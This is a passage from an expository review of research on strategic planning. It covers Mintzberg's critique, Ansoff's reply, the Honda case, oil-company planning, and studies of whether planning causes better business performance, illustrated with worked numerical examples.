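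But the trial takes time, and the importers may move into the market while it runs. If the delay reduces the revenue from a successful launch to $1.2 million, the average gain is zero. Below that, the trial loses money on average, and the managers should do nothing. Moving in small steps therefore works well only when waiting does little to shrink the opportunity and a small version of the action reveals a lot about the full one.

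### Ansoff's reply to Mintzberg

In 1990 Mintzberg published an article that, in his own summary, criticized "the dominant Harvard view of strategy making". That view was Kenneth Andrews's, and it starts from a list of strengths and weaknesses. Mintzberg objected that managers often can't know their strengths just by thinking about them. The scale maker's managers may list the calibration workshop as a strength, but they will only find out whether pharmacists care about calibration by trying to sell to them. If he is right, managers have to act before they can finish the analysis.

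Igor Ansoff, whose *Corporate Strategy* had made him the most prominent advocate of planning, replied in the same journal in 1991. He argued that Mintzberg had turned a description of how some managers behave into advice for all of them. Ansoff accepted that trial and error can work where an organization's surroundings change slowly, but he thought a company that waits for a strategy to emerge will be too late where they change quickly. He argued that managers who think first can rule out the worst options without trying them and start to respond before a change arrives. They can still learn from each trial and think again.

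This is a good objection because it concerns what an organization loses by waiting, and the value of small steps depends on that loss. It also shows that planning and learning are compatible. Mintzberg called his answer "Learning 1, Planning 0", but his considered position is less one-sided. He wrote in 1994 that all viable strategies arguably have both deliberate and emergent qualities. He thought a purely deliberate strategy showed an unwillingness to learn and a purely emergent one an unwillingness to think.

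Mintzberg and Ansoff did disagree about when formal planning is useful. Mintzberg expected it to help mostly in stable surroundings, where a plan stays valid long enough to carry out, while Ansoff expected it to matter more as change became faster. Researchers have since compared stable and unstable industries, which can settle the question in a way that case histories and definitions can't.

### The three fallacies

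Mintzberg's fullest attack on planning was his book *The Rise and Fall of Strategic Planning* (1994), which he summarized in a two-part article. The first part, *Rethinking Strategic Planning* (Mintzberg, 1994), defined planning narrowly, as a formal procedure that produces an explicit, integrated set of decisions. A weekend retreat to talk about the company's future doesn't count unless somebody divides it into steps and schedules them. The article then argued that planning in this sense rests on three mistaken assumptions, which Mintzberg called the fallacies of predetermination, detachment and formalization.

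The fallacy of predetermination is the assumption that managers can know enough about the future to fix a course in advance. Fixing a course makes sense only if the organization can control its surroundings, predict them or count on them to stay the same. Mintzberg cites the forecasting researcher Spyros Makridakis, who thought seasonal patterns may be predictable but predicting discontinuities, such as a new technology or a sudden price rise, is "practically impossible". The surroundings also have to stay the same while managers write the plan and the board approves it. Mintzberg gives the example of a strategy due on 1 June and approved by the board on the 15th, a schedule that assumes competitors won't act in the meantime.

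Ansoff had a partial answer to this in 1965. He advised firms to plan only as far ahead as they could forecast to within about 20%. Mintzberg ridiculed the idea, asking how anyone could predict predictability. A firm can begin to estimate it by checking its old forecasts. If the scale maker's sales forecasts have typically been wrong by 6% after one year, 15% after two and 30% after three, its planning horizon is a little over two years. This works as long as the future is about as predictable as the past, so a discontinuity could still surprise the company.

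The argument counts against planning in general only if organizations also can't change their plans when they are surprised. Mintzberg says they can't, and calls a flexible plan an oxymoron. He quotes the economist W. Arthur Lewis in support, who wrote that planners who have made thousands of interlocking calculations will resist revising any of them. But Lewis was writing about governments that direct a whole economy. The scale maker's plan is far simpler, and its managers review it every quarter. The argument is strong against detailed plans that run for many years and much weaker against a short plan that managers revise often.

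Mintzberg gives a second reason why planning is inflexible, and it applies to short plans too. Planners usually divide their work by the company's existing products and departments, so they tend to propose changes within those categories, but a major change often requires new ones. The scale maker's planners could revise their school and pharmacy figures every quarter and still not see that the company was becoming a service business.

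The fallacy of detachment is the assumption that the people who make a strategy can stay away from the work it concerns. Senior managers who stay away depend on reports, which Mintzberg thinks are a poor substitute for seeing the work directly. Figures arrive late, leave out whatever is hard to count and combine cases that differ in important ways. He cites research showing that effective managers rely heavily on gossip, hearsay and other scraps of information. When a strategy fails, the people who wrote it tend to blame those who carried it out, although a strategy the organization can't carry out is a bad one.

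Mintzberg's main example is the Battle of Passchendaele in 1917, where, by his figure, 250,000 British troops fell. Senior officers had completed their plan before the steady rain began, and reportedly none of them visited the battlefield in four months. The Army Chief of Staff learned only afterwards that he had been sending men through a sea of mud. But the example doesn't fully support Mintzberg's point, because he also says that formal reports on the state of the battlefield existed, and that headquarters first ignored them and then ordered them stopped. The reports were apparently accurate enough, and the commanders would have done better to read them.

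The argument from detachment holds if the crucial information can't reach planners in usable form and if formal planning keeps them away from operations. The second condition is doubtful for many organizations. The planning expert George Steiner surveyed mostly large companies, and his resulting list of ten planning pitfalls included the failure to involve line managers (the managers who run operations). Mintzberg himself wrote that by 1994 planners had widely accepted that line managers must be in charge of strategy.

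The meta-analysis by George, Walker and Monster provides weak evidence against detachment as the main problem. If detachment were the main problem, wider participation in planning should go with better performance, but participation was the aspect of planning most weakly linked to performance. The evidence is weak because a participation score records how many people took part, not how much they knew about the customers.

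The fallacy of formalization is the assumption that a procedure can produce a strategy. Planning is analysis, which breaks a problem into parts, but creating a strategy takes synthesis, which combines many pieces of information into a new idea. Mintzberg looked through the diagrams in planning textbooks for the step that creates the strategy and found none that explained how it happens. He also writes that planning preserves existing categories, while creativity makes new ones or rearranges the old (quoted from the book in Thinkers50's *Mintzberg On Strategic Planning*).

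Mintzberg also says that planning theorists prescribed how to make strategy without first studying how managers make it. He contrasts them with Frederick Taylor, who broke factory work into standard movements in the early twentieth century and insisted on fully understanding a job before prescribing how to do it.

His evidence that formal systems fail is weaker. He cites the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who concluded that Robert McNamara's planning and budgeting system for the US government had "failed everywhere and at all times". He also cites General Electric, where Jack Welch became chief executive and scrapped a celebrated planning system in the early 1980s. Both failures are prominent, but they don't come from a representative sample of planning systems. He also lists "artificial intelligence" and "expert systems" among the tools that never worked at the strategic level, but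 that is evidence only about the software of his day.

General Electric's experience is more useful as a reply to advocates, who often blamed failed planning systems on a lack of support from top management. Mintzberg replied that hardly any management technique had ever had more support, and that General Electric may have given planning too much. The excuse also makes planning hard to test, because no failure can count against the process if every failure is blamed on too little support from managers.

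The argument about formalization is plausible if it means that no procedure guarantees a good new idea, but that doesn't rule out procedures helping people have one. Requiring managers to propose five alternatives before choosing, for example, gives them a reason to keep thinking after the first. George, Walker and Monster cite later research by George and others in which creative people flourished during strategic planning and championed the resulting plan. To rule out any role for planning in creating strategy, Mintzberg would have to show that such procedures usually suppress more good ideas than they prompt.

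### What Mintzberg leaves for planners to do

Mintzberg thought "strategic programming" was a better name for planning, because it works out the consequences of a strategy that somebody already has. He didn't tell organizations to stop planning. In his account, planners first state the strategy clearly, then break it down into programmes and action plans, and finally change budgets, objectives and routines to match. At a supermarket chain he studied, the entrepreneur in charge had already decided to expand into shopping centres, and planning settled how many stores to open and when.

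Programming a strategy makes sense, he argued, when conditions are stable or under the organization's control. It suits large organizations with expensive equipment and simple but closely linked operations, such as airlines, retail banks and post offices. Managers can use the plans to direct each department, help win over outsiders such as lenders, and assess results. When conditions are unstable, such precise plans can do harm because they commit people to a course before they have finished learning.

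Planners can do more than write plans. They have time to study figures that busy managers ignore, and they can look for emergent strategies in parts of the organization that senior managers rarely see. If a planner at the scale maker had broken revenue down by customer, they would have noticed the jewellers. Mintzberg warns against making such a discovery official too quickly, since it may take time to see whether a new pattern works.

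Roger Martin, a former dean of the Rotman School of Management in Toronto, made a different criticism in *The Big Lie of Strategic Planning* (2014). As George, Walker and Monster summarize it, planning lulls managers into believing that they can control strategy. Martin reasoned that a company can plan its costs fairly well because it decides how many people to hire and how much space to rent, but its customers decide its revenue. A spreadsheet that projects both for five years makes them look equally controllable, and managers who fill it in may feel that they have a strategy when they have only a detailed budget. Martin also criticized managers who cite emergent strategy as a reason to put off hard choices.

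If Martin is right, planning could raise managers' confidence more than it raises performance. This might explain part of the common-source bias in the meta-analysis, because more confident managers would rate their company's results more highly. But the bias has other possible causes, so it only weakly supports his view.

### Honda in America

Both sides cite Honda's entry into the American motorcycle market more often than any other case. American motorcycles in the 1950s were powerful and noisy, and their riders wore leather. Honda arrived in 1959, and *Driving through the spin on Honda's big success* (Kay, 2004) reports that five years later the company made half the motorcycles sold in the country. Its best seller was the Super Cub, which had a small 50cc engine, and its advertisements said "you meet the nicest people on a Honda".

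In a 1975 report for the British government, the Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a management consultancy, argued that Honda had built up very large production volumes in Japan, which lowered its cost per motorcycle, and had used this advantage to capture foreign markets. Kay says the report presented the events as a model example of an orchestrated Japanese attack on western markets. A Harvard Business School case study drew on the report, and a generation of students learned about Honda's success as a triumph of deliberate strategy.

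Richard Pascale of Stanford interviewed the executives who had run Honda's American launch and published their story in 1984. They told him they had little strategy beyond seeing whether they could sell something in America. They expected to sell mainly larger motorcycles and thought the Super Cub was too small for Americans. But the larger machines broke down because Americans rode them farther and faster than the Japanese did. The team had been using Super Cubs to run errands around Los Angeles, and people kept asking about them. With its larger models in trouble, Honda began to sell the small one.

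In Mintzberg's terms, Honda's decision to enter America was deliberate on either account. *Decision-Making by Precedent and the Founding of American Honda*, a 2016 working paper by Casadesus-Masanell and Heilbron, describes how Honda's chief strategist, Takeo Fujisawa, had a committee study foreign markets. The committee's head, Kihachiro Kawashima, visited five American cities in 1958, and Fujisawa then chose the United States and sent him back to run the subsidiary. On Pascale's account, Honda's intention to lead with its larger motorcycles went unrealized at first, and leading with the Super Cub was an emergent strategy.

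Mintzberg used Pascale's story against the planners, and in 1996 he collected several writings on it in *The "Honda Effect" Revisited*. Michael Goold, who had co-written the BCG report, defended it by saying that it was for an industry in crisis and so had to take a managerial view rather than a historical one. Mintzberg replied that the managerial view was the problem, because managers who read the report would conclude that they should sit in their offices and analyse their competitors, which was not how Honda had found its strategy.

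Each of them was right about a different question. The British manufacturer Norton Villiers Triumph needed to know whether it could compete with Honda's costs, which didn't depend on the history of the Super Cub. According to Classic Bike Guide's *Boston Consulting Group's Report*, one of BCG's options was to make 15,000 to 20,000 motorcycles a year and sell them at 30 to 40 per cent above Japanese prices. Whether that could work depended on costs and customers. But a manager who wants to know how to find a strategy as good as Honda's needs the history, and BCG had inferred Honda's intentions from its results. Those results, low costs and rising sales, would have followed from either a master plan or a lucky discovery by a low-cost manufacturer.

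Casadesus-Masanell and Heilbron gathered new evidence on the case by interviewing the last surviving member of the original American team and two of Honda's first American dealers, and by obtaining recorded interviews with Kawashima from 1998. They accept BCG's explanation of why Honda succeeded economically, but think both familiar accounts of its decisions are wrong. Fujisawa couldn't have ordered many of the choices, because he didn't know they had come up. Kawashima asked himself what Fujisawa, his boss and former mentor, would have done, and followed the precedents Fujisawa had set in Japan, rather than simply seizing short-term chances to sell.

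Casadesus-Masanell and Heilbron conclude that such a strategy is neither deliberate nor emergent. That depends on whose intentions count. Kawashima's choices were emergent if only the intentions of senior management in Tokyo count, and deliberate if his own do. The history is more interesting than the terminology because it suggests that an organization can act consistently without a detailed plan or luck, if the people it sends out have absorbed how their superiors think. The evidence is still largely what participants remembered decades later, and Kawashima gave his interviews for the company's own fiftieth anniversary.

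If Pascale's account is even roughly accurate, Honda is a counterexample to the claim that a major business success must come from a strategy that managers worked out beforehand. But one case can't show how often strategies emerge this way, or whether companies that rely on emergence do better than companies that plan. Consultants and professors studied Honda because it succeeded, and they would not have studied a manufacturer that sent three people abroad without a strategy and sold nothing.

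The case also doesn't show how much Honda gained from the discovery and how much from the strengths it already had. Honda was already one of the four leading motorcycle makers in Japan, with 18.9% of the market in 1957, and it had a cheap, reliable small motorcycle ready to sell. A company without those strengths could have had the same encounters in Los Angeles and gained nothing. So many theorists have drawn lessons from Honda that Mair's *Learning from Japan?* examines how accurate their accounts are.

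### Do the critics lack evidence?

Because the average correlation in their meta-analysis was positive, George, Walker and Monster conclude that the critiques of planning "seem to lack empirical grounding".

Some of what the critics wrote does conflict with that result. Mintzberg claimed that planning had more often ruined strategic thinking, and that where it took over managers' discretion "the results were devastating". If that were typical, organizations that plan more should perform worse on average, unless they started with a large advantage. He also wrote that researchers who set out to prove that planning pays "never did prove anything of the kind". One review he cites for this, Boyd's, found modest positive correlations. Mintzberg was right that these didn't prove causation, but readers of his article would not have guessed that they were positive.

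A positive correlation between planning and performance is not evidence for or against the claim that strategies don't come from plans. Imagine 100 companies that all find their strategies by accident. Half of them then write detailed plans to carry them out, and the plans help. The planners will perform better on average, and a researcher will find a positive correlation, even though no strategy came from a plan. Mintzberg's account of strategic programming predicts this result for companies in stable surroundings. But planning would also correlate with performance if it did produce good strategies.

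To test the claim, a researcher would have to check whether each major strategic change in a large sample of organizations had appeared in a plan before anyone acted on it, then compare how the planned and unplanned changes turned out. None of the 87 correlations in the meta-analysis measures this. Mintzberg's case histories come closer, but they cover too few organizations to show how common emergent strategies are, and they don't compare performance.

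George, Walker and Monster also say there is no support for the critics' claim that planning works only in simple, routine organizations, but their meta-analysis didn't test that claim. Their comparisons by sector and country didn't separate simple organizations from complex ones. They also acknowledge that they found no studies of planning in systems where several organizations work together.

Interest in such tests fell just as the critics were gaining ground. Wolf and Floyd counted 32 articles on strategic planning in the *Strategic Management Journal* from 1980 to 1989, but only nine from 1990 onwards, one of them after 2000. They say researchers lost interest around 1994 because Miller and Cardinal's meta-analysis seemed to have largely answered whether planning improves performance, and because Mintzberg's argument that real strategy doesn't come from strategic plans matched what was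 happening in business at the time. Some researchers who continued asked instead how planning and emergent strategy work together in the same organization.

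## The middle view: plans that guide adaptation

Many researchers now think that planning and emergent strategy work together. On this view, a company benefits more from the process of planning than from the document, because the process helps managers learn what the others know, agree on what matters most and notice changes early. The company also expects them to depart from the plan when something better turns up.

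Wolf and Floyd trace this view to Mintzberg's attack on planning. Earlier researchers mostly assumed that top managers make strategy and everyone else carries it out. Later researchers accepted that middle managers start many strategies, and asked how a planning system could connect middle managers' work with what headquarters wants. They also had to explain why results varied so widely between studies. In Miller and Cardinal's meta-analysis, the correlations with planning ranged from −0.21 to 0.71 for profitability and from −0.31 to 0.75 for growth. Miller and Cardinal attribute most of this variation to research method, but results would also vary widely if companies used the same planning procedure in different ways.

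### How the oil companies changed their planning

Grant (2003), in *Strategic planning in a turbulent environment*, complained that both sides of the debate relied on caricatures of planning and had little evidence on how companies actually do it. To get some, he studied closely how eight oil majors, all among the largest in the world, did their planning.

Planning is hard in the oil industry because a new field can take a decade to develop and its value depends on a price nobody controls. Until 1970 the price hardly moved, so planners could extend the trend. Exporting countries roughly quadrupled the price in 1973 and 1974, it more than doubled again around 1979, and in 1986 it fell by more than half within months. If Mintzberg was right that planning suits stable conditions, these swings should have led the oil companies to give it up.

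The companies kept formal planning, but Grant found that they had changed it fundamentally since the end of the 1970s. They planned over shorter periods and relied less on price forecasts. They cut their central planning staffs and made the managers who ran each business responsible for its plan. They wrote shorter documents and spent more of the process in discussion. Headquarters gave each business fewer instructions about what to do and focused on the results it expected.

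Grant called the outcome planned emergence. The business units work out their own strategies, and the planning system coordinates them within clear corporate guidelines and demanding performance targets. Headquarters might require each unit to earn 12% on its capital, stay within a spending limit and avoid certain countries. The managers of the North Sea unit would then choose which fields to develop, defend the choice in a meeting and agree to targets. Guidelines can also remain useful when a forecast proves wrong. A company that plans every project around $30 a barrel must redo its plans if the price halves, but a rule that new fields must break even at $15 still works.

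This is close to what Mintzberg and Waters call the umbrella strategy, in which leaders set limits and others decide within them. Grant showed that a formal planning system can set those limits, a role that Mintzberg's account of planning as programming leaves out.

The companies made many of their biggest decisions, such as acquisitions, outside the annual planning cycle, when an opportunity came up. They used the planning system mainly to give managers a common background for decisions, make units compare their intentions, and let headquarters hold them to their targets. So Mintzberg was largely right about these companies' strategies, which seldom originated in the planning process, but wrong that a formal system can't adapt.

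Grant judged that the systems had made the companies more adaptable and responsive, but he saw little innovation or sophisticated analysis in the systems themselves. His study can't show that they made the companies more profitable, because it had no non-planners for comparison and covered only eight companies, all giants that had survived the price shocks. We need larger samples for evidence on performance.

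### Specific plans that managers revise

Brews and Hunt (1999), in *Learning to plan and planning to learn*, analysed the planning practices of 656 firms to settle the dispute between Ansoff and Mintzberg. They compared formal planning with incrementalism, the step-by-step approach Quinn described.

A plan can be both specific and flexible, and Brews and Hunt concluded that good planning includes both qualities, especially in unstable environments. The scale maker's plan to sign a wholesaler by June is specific. It is also flexible if the managers meet in April, learn that the wholesaler is about to merge with an importer, and switch to another wholesaler. A vague plan to "grow in health care" would be harder to revise, because nothing they learned in April would clearly contradict it.

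The relation between planning and performance had the same direction in stable and unstable environments, but firms in unstable environments had much better developed planning capabilities and plans that were easier to change. These findings support Ansoff on the narrow question of whether instability makes formal planning useless. But Ansoff had treated trial and error as a method for slow-moving industries, while Brews and Hunt found it was most clearly part of good planning in unstable ones.

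Their other main result was that planning was associated with better performance only in firms that had planned formally for at least four years. In 1969 John Argenti had promised that profits would begin to respond within a year. If Brews and Hunt are right, a researcher who studies firms in their second year of planning should expect to find no link to better performance, and many managers will give up before planning could help them.

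The obvious explanation is that managers get better at planning with practice. In the first year, the scale maker's managers don't know which figures to collect or how much to trust the sales forecast. By the fifth, they have four old plans to compare with what happened. Strategies also take years to affect profits.

But the same pattern could appear even if planning did nothing, because unsuccessful firms may be more likely to stop planning. Suppose 100 companies start to plan, and half of them are successful for reasons unrelated to planning. Each year 20% of the unsuccessful planners stop because planning doesn't seem to help, while only 5% of the successful ones do. After four years, about 41 successful companies and 20 unsuccessful ones still plan. Two thirds of the experienced planners are therefore successful, compared with half of the beginners. To distinguish this effect from learning,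 researchers would have to follow the same firms from their first plan and keep those that stop planning in the sample.

In *Strategic Planning in Unstable Environments*, Brews and Purohit (2007) surveyed 886 firms in several countries and found that firms plan more as their environment becomes less stable. The increase was strongest for generative planning, in which managers use the process to draw new ideas from employees, and transactive planning, in which they keep adjusting the plan in response to feedback from employees and customers. Symbolic planning (missions and visions) and rational planning (formal analysis) were more closely associated with firm size. Grant's oil companies therefore seem to have been fairly typical in planning more flexibly as their surroundings became less predictable, though this common response could still be mistaken.

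### Planning combined with decentralized decisions

The middle view makes a more precise claim than that planning helps and that flexibility helps. It holds that each makes the other more useful. Researchers test such a claim with an interaction term. Let P be how much a company plans and D how far it lets lower-level managers make strategic decisions, both in standard deviations from the average. The model is

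performance = a + bP + cD + dPD,

so one more standard deviation of planning changes performance by b + dD. If b is 0.15 and d is 0.10 (invented figures), planning adds 0.25 in a company one standard deviation above average on decentralization and only 0.05 in one that is a standard deviation below. The middle view needs d to be positive. If d is zero, planning and decentralization may both be good ideas, but a company gains nothing extra from combining them.

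Torben Andersen is the researcher most associated with this combination. His 2000 and 2004 articles used survey data to relate planning, measured by its formality, and decentralized strategy making to performance. Wolf and Floyd cite the 2004 article, together with Grant's, for the view that planning gives managers throughout a company a framework within which they can adapt, and that decentralized planning improves both decisions and their execution. They also list both of Andersen's articles among the studies that leave the relation between planning and performance inconclusive, particularly on which conditions matter. His work makes the combination plausible but hasn't settled whether it raises performance.

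Kohtamäki (2016) looked at learning instead of decentralization. In 182 small and medium-sized software firms, planning was more strongly related to performance where firms were better at strategic learning, which roughly means collecting new knowledge, spreading it and acting on it. Kohtamäki measured performance both before and after, which is better than most of this literature because it allows a comparison of firms that started at the same level of performance. Those firms may still differ in other ways, such as the quality of their managers.

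*A moderated-mediated examination of the relations among strategic planning, organizational learning, slack* (2020) adds another condition. It proposes that firms benefit from planning only when they learn something from it and have the slack, meaning spare money or people, to act on what they learned. Suppose the scale maker's planners discover the jewellers who want their scales serviced, but the workshop is booked until Christmas and the firm can't afford another technician. The firm then gains nothing from the discovery. The data come from a single point in time, and profitable firms have more slack to begin with, so the study can't show that slack makes planning more effective.

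### How planning could reach performance

Wolf and Floyd separate the proximate outcomes of planning, such as coordination and commitment, from distal ones such as profit and adaptation. In 1983, William King criticized researchers for skipping the proximate outcomes, and many later studies measured only those. A study that finds better coordination among planners has tested only the first step from planning to performance, and the effect on performance can be much smaller. If planning correlates at 0.3 with coordination, coordination correlates at 0.3 with performance, and planning affects performance in no other way, then planning correlates with performance at 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. At that correlation, about 53 of every 100 above-median planners would be above the median in performance. The total effect could be larger if planning works through several such channels together.

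**Shared information.** The sales director of the scale company knows that pharmacists ask about certificates, and the foreman knows how long certification takes. If they discuss this in a planning meeting first, the company avoids promising scales it can't yet sell. Ann Langley found in 1988 that organizations used planning for internal communication, among other things, and sometimes to make sense of decisions they had already made. *Strategic Planning as Practice* (Langley and Lusiani, 2025) reviews research on what planners and managers do with plans.

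The written plan can also help here, depending on its form. Shaw, Brown and Bromiley compared plans that told a connected story with bullet-point plans, and argued that readers need the story to understand how the firm's situation leads to the proposed actions. This matters more if the plan is supposed to guide adaptation. A salesman who has read only "sign wholesaler by June" doesn't know what to do when the wholesaler merges, but he can look for a substitute if he has also read that the company wants a wholesaler because it can't yet afford its own sales team.

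The evidence that planning spreads information is weaker than it looks, because sharing information also improves planning. *Knowledge Management Activities and Strategic Planning Capability Development*, a mail survey of British high-technology firms, treats planning ability as the result and reports that firms that distributed information widely and kept good organizational memory became better at planning. A correlation between planning and shared information could therefore come from either direction.

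**Coordination between units** is one of the channels with the best evidence. Ketokivi and Castañer (2004), whom Wolf and Floyd cite, studied position bias, which is managers' tendency to put their own department's goals ahead of the organization's. They found less of it where managers had taken part in planning and had been told the resulting priorities. A production manager may still want long runs of one model and a sales manager may still want many models, but both are more likely to know which the company needs this year. The companies Grant studied used planning for the same purpose on a larger scale. Neither study shows how much profit the better coordination brought.

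**Commitment.** People may work harder for a plan they helped to write. Langley called this the "group therapy" role of planning. When she and two colleagues later analysed strategic plans from public and non-profit organizations, they found a lot of inclusive, optimistic language that seemed meant to win members over. Such language doesn't guarantee commitment, though. Langley and Lusiani describe a study by Eriksson and Lehtimäki, who saw "participation by command" in one city's strategic plan. The city presented its planning as a joint effort while those at the top controlled it, and words such as "must" and "require" left no room for alternatives. Employees who see through this may end up less committed than employees who were never consulted.

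Commitment can also hinder the adaptation that the middle view calls for. The more effort people have put into a plan, the harder they may find it to abandon, as W. Arthur Lewis's planners did after making thousands of calculations. A company would want its staff committed to the goal but flexible about the method, and a questionnaire about commitment to "the strategy" can't distinguish between the two.

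**Earlier notice of change.** Planning makes managers look outside the company at regular intervals, so they may see a threat before it shows up in the accounts. The evidence comes mostly from cases. According to Wolf and Floyd, Jarzabkowski found that planning practices sometimes preserve the existing strategy, but that change tends to follow when planning leads people to reinterpret their situation. Regular planning meetings therefore don't guarantee that managers will recognize a threat, since the scale maker could review falling school orders every quarter for three years and dismiss each fall as one bad quarter.

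An organization may also notice a change without being able to do anything about it. Shell's planners considered scenarios in which the Russian state would try to take control of the country's oil and gas reserves, but Shell still had to cede control of its large Sakhalin project to state-owned Gazprom in 2006. The scenarios may have helped Shell get better terms, but we can't know what terms it would have gotten without them.

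Planning can also help an organization without changing how its members think or work. In Langley's research, organizations used it as "public relations", to look competent to funders and regulators. Langley and Lusiani report that venture capitalists were more likely to finance new firms whose business plans presented a comprehensible identity and a plausible link from past to future. A firm that gets money this way will perform better, and a survey will record a benefit of planning that, in this case, does come from the document.

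### Did anyone carry out the plan?

Most researchers have measured whether a company made a plan and then looked at its profits, without checking whether it carried out the plan. Amoo, Lodorfos and Mahtab (2022), in *Over Half a Century of Strategic Planning Performance Research*, consider this omission the most important reason for the field's inconsistent results.

The omission can make planning look weaker than it is. Suppose a plan adds $100,000 a year to profit if managers carry it out and nothing if they don't, and that four in ten companies carry out their plans. Companies that plan will then earn an average of $40,000 a year more than those that don't. If each plan also takes up $30,000 of managers' time, the difference shrinks to $10,000, which is almost certainly too small for a study of 50 companies to detect. That average is the right estimate for a manager who is no more likely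 than others to carry out the plan, but it is too low for one who will.

Measuring implementation could introduce another bias, because companies that carry out their plans probably have better managers, who would do well with or without a plan. Comparing these companies with everyone else would make planning look too good. Some questionnaires already mix in implementation and monitoring, and their results lean toward overstating the benefit of planning. Across the literature, this bias and the error from ignoring implementation may partly cancel, but nobody knows how much.

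Amoo and colleagues propose, but do not test, two ways to bring implementation into the analysis. It could be a mediator, meaning that planning improves implementation, which in turn improves performance. Or it could be a moderator, meaning that planning improves performance only in companies that are good at implementation for other reasons. In the first case, a company that is bad at carrying out decisions should plan more. In the second, it should fix its execution before it puts any effort into planning. Researchers who confuse the two will also misread their regressions. If planning works entirely through implementation and they hold implementation constant, the coefficient for planning will drop to zero, and they will wrongly conclude that planning does nothing.

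The middle view also makes implementation harder to measure, because managers who adapt a plan don't carry it out as written. The scale maker planned to hire a sales team after two years and never did. The managers were right to drop the team if the wholesaler was selling more than anyone had expected, but they failed to implement the plan if they just forgot about it. A researcher who counts completed tasks would give the company the same low score in either case. To tell the two cases apart, the researcher would have to ask whether anyone consulted the plan when the decision came up, and why they departed from it.

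### What would count against the middle view

Almost any outcome can be made to fit the advice to plan but stay flexible. If a company fails, we can say it was too rigid if it kept to its plan, or that it lost focus if it changed course. If it succeeds, we can credit either its plan or its ability to adapt. The advice can be tested only if researchers score a company's flexibility before they know how well the company did. Studies based on interviews with managers of successful companies, such as Grant's, can't meet this standard.

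The interaction is the most direct test when scores are taken in advance. It would count against the middle view if large studies found that rigid planners do as well as flexible ones, or that planning helps just as much in companies that learn little and decide everything at the top. Kohtamäki's result supports the middle view on this point, but it comes from small and medium-sized firms in one industry.

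An experiment could separate the effect of the planning process from the effect of the written plan. Researchers would help one randomly chosen group of companies write their own plans and give a second group finished plans of the same quality, written by consultants after the same research. If both groups performed equally well, the planning process would have added nothing. Capon and colleagues' study of large manufacturers gives some reason to expect that content matters, because companies whose plans dealt with long-term resource allocation did better than those whose plans mostly projected budgets. But people who think harder in meetings presumably also write better plans.

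Researchers could also test whether planning helps companies respond to sudden shocks, for example by counting the weeks each company took to cut its spending after the oil price collapsed in 1986. If planning gives earlier notice and better coordination, companies that planned more should have cut sooner. A slower response from those companies would support Mintzberg's charge that planning makes organizations inflexible.

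One result already counts against the middle view. If planning works through its effect on people, involving more of them should correlate with performance at least as strongly as formal procedure does. In the meta-analysis by George, Walker and Monster, the correlation was weaker for participation than for formal procedure. Defenders can point to the small number of studies and the crude measures of participation, but these replies would be more convincing if the view's supporters had predicted the weak result beforehand.

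## Does planning cause better performance, or do better organizations plan?

Organizations that plan more perform somewhat better on average, but this correlation could arise even if planning had no effect. Good performance might lead to planning, good managers might produce both, or the worst planners might have closed before anyone surveyed them.

### How a correlation can arise without an effect

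Planning takes time and money, and successful companies have more of both. Gibson and Cassar found that small firms often start to plan after a period of growth rather than before it, according to *Small Business Planning is Sticky* (Mole and Goswami, 2025), a study from the UK's Enterprise Research Centre. Reverse causation can also hide a benefit of planning if managers start to plan when they expect trouble, as those at the slow-growing Canadian companies may have done.

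Management quality is harder to account for, because it can affect both planning and performance. Suppose planning has no effect on performance, and half of 400 companies have good managers. Of the well-managed companies, 70% plan, compared with 30% of the badly managed ones. Whether or not they plan, 75% of the well-managed companies and 25% of the badly managed ones perform well.

| | Planners | Of these, performing well | Non-planners | Of these, performing well |
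| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good managers | 140 | 105 (75%) | 60 | 45 (75%) |
| Bad managers | 60 | 15 (25%) | 140 | 35 (25%) |
| All companies | 200 | 120 (60%) | 200 | 80 (40%) |

Among all companies, 60% of planners and 40% of non-planners perform well, which gives a correlation of 0.20, close to the average in the meta-analysis by George, Walker and Monster. In general, a common cause produces a correlation equal to the product of its own correlations with the two measures, here 0.4 × 0.5.

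If researchers knew which companies had good managers, they could compare planners with non-planners within each row and would find no difference. In practice, they have only rough measures of management quality, such as years of education. If such a measure correlates at 0.7 with actual quality, holding it constant lowers the correlation between planning and performance from 0.20 to about 0.11. About half of a completely spurious relation would remain after "controlling for management quality", and it would look like an effect of planning.

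Closures can distort the comparison too. Suppose 100 businesses plan and 100 don't, and 40 in each group are sound. Before the survey, 30 of the unsound planners close, but only 10 of the unsound non-planners do. Among the businesses left to survey, 57% of planners are sound (40 of 70), compared with 44% of non-planners (40 of 90). Planning didn't make any business sounder, though it may have helped some founders give up sooner.

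### Following new ventures from the start

Researchers can reduce reverse causation by following people who are just starting a business, because a business that hasn't opened yet has no past profits to spend on planning. Two groups did this with the same Swedish survey and reached different conclusions. Delmar and Shane argued in 2003 that planning helps founders make decisions, develop their ventures faster and avoid abandoning them. A year later, Honig and Karlsson found no clear benefit and argued that founders write plans largely because other people expect them to.

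Honig and Karlsson followed 396 people for two years. At the first interview, 22.5% had a formal written plan for outsiders to read. These planners' odds of keeping their ventures going were about 1.8 times those of the others, but the difference was not statistically significant at the 5% level. Planners were no more likely to become profitable.

The dispute continued for a decade. Honig and Samuelsson (2014), in *Data replication and extension*, followed 623 ventures from 1998 to 2010 and stressed how much sample selection can affect the result. Delmar (2015) replied in *A Response to Honig and Samuelsson (2014)* that most of their claims were incorrect. Davidsson (2015), in a commentary also titled *Data replication and extension*, connected the exchange to wider problems in how entrepreneurship researchers work.

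Honig, Karlsson and Samuelsson then worked with Hopp and Greene, who had found benefits from planning, on *Revisiting the influence of institutional forces on the written business plan* (2018). The group reproduced the 2004 results exactly from the original file. It also gave the Swedish data to three teams of doctoral students and asked each to repeat the study from its published description. All three teams found that planners were significantly more likely to keep going, and none found an effect on profitability.

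The teams had to make many choices that the original article didn't settle. They used different questions to decide who had become profitable, and one team counted inactive ventures as failures while another didn't. The original article reports that 37.5% of ventures survived, but Hopp and colleagues suspect this was the share that gave up.

Hopp and colleagues also tried every possible combination of control variables, about 131,000. Planning was positively related to survival in every one. That relation was statistically significant in 71% of combinations with the original data, 85% with one team's data and almost all with the other two teams' data. The relation between planning and profitability was never significant.

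The way planners were defined may have strengthened the survival result. Honig and Karlsson classified founders using only the first interview, while the student teams also counted plans finished later in the two years. Founders who were still working after two years had more time to finish a plan than those who gave up after three months, so some may have become planners because they kept going. This can't explain Honig and Karlsson's original estimate, but that estimate was also the least certain.

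A venture counted as surviving if somebody was still trying to start it, so Hopp and colleagues think "persistence" would be a better word. Determined people may both write plans and refuse to quit, and a founder who spends two years on a bad idea is worse off than one who drops it after two months. The Swedish data therefore don't show that planning makes new ventures more successful.

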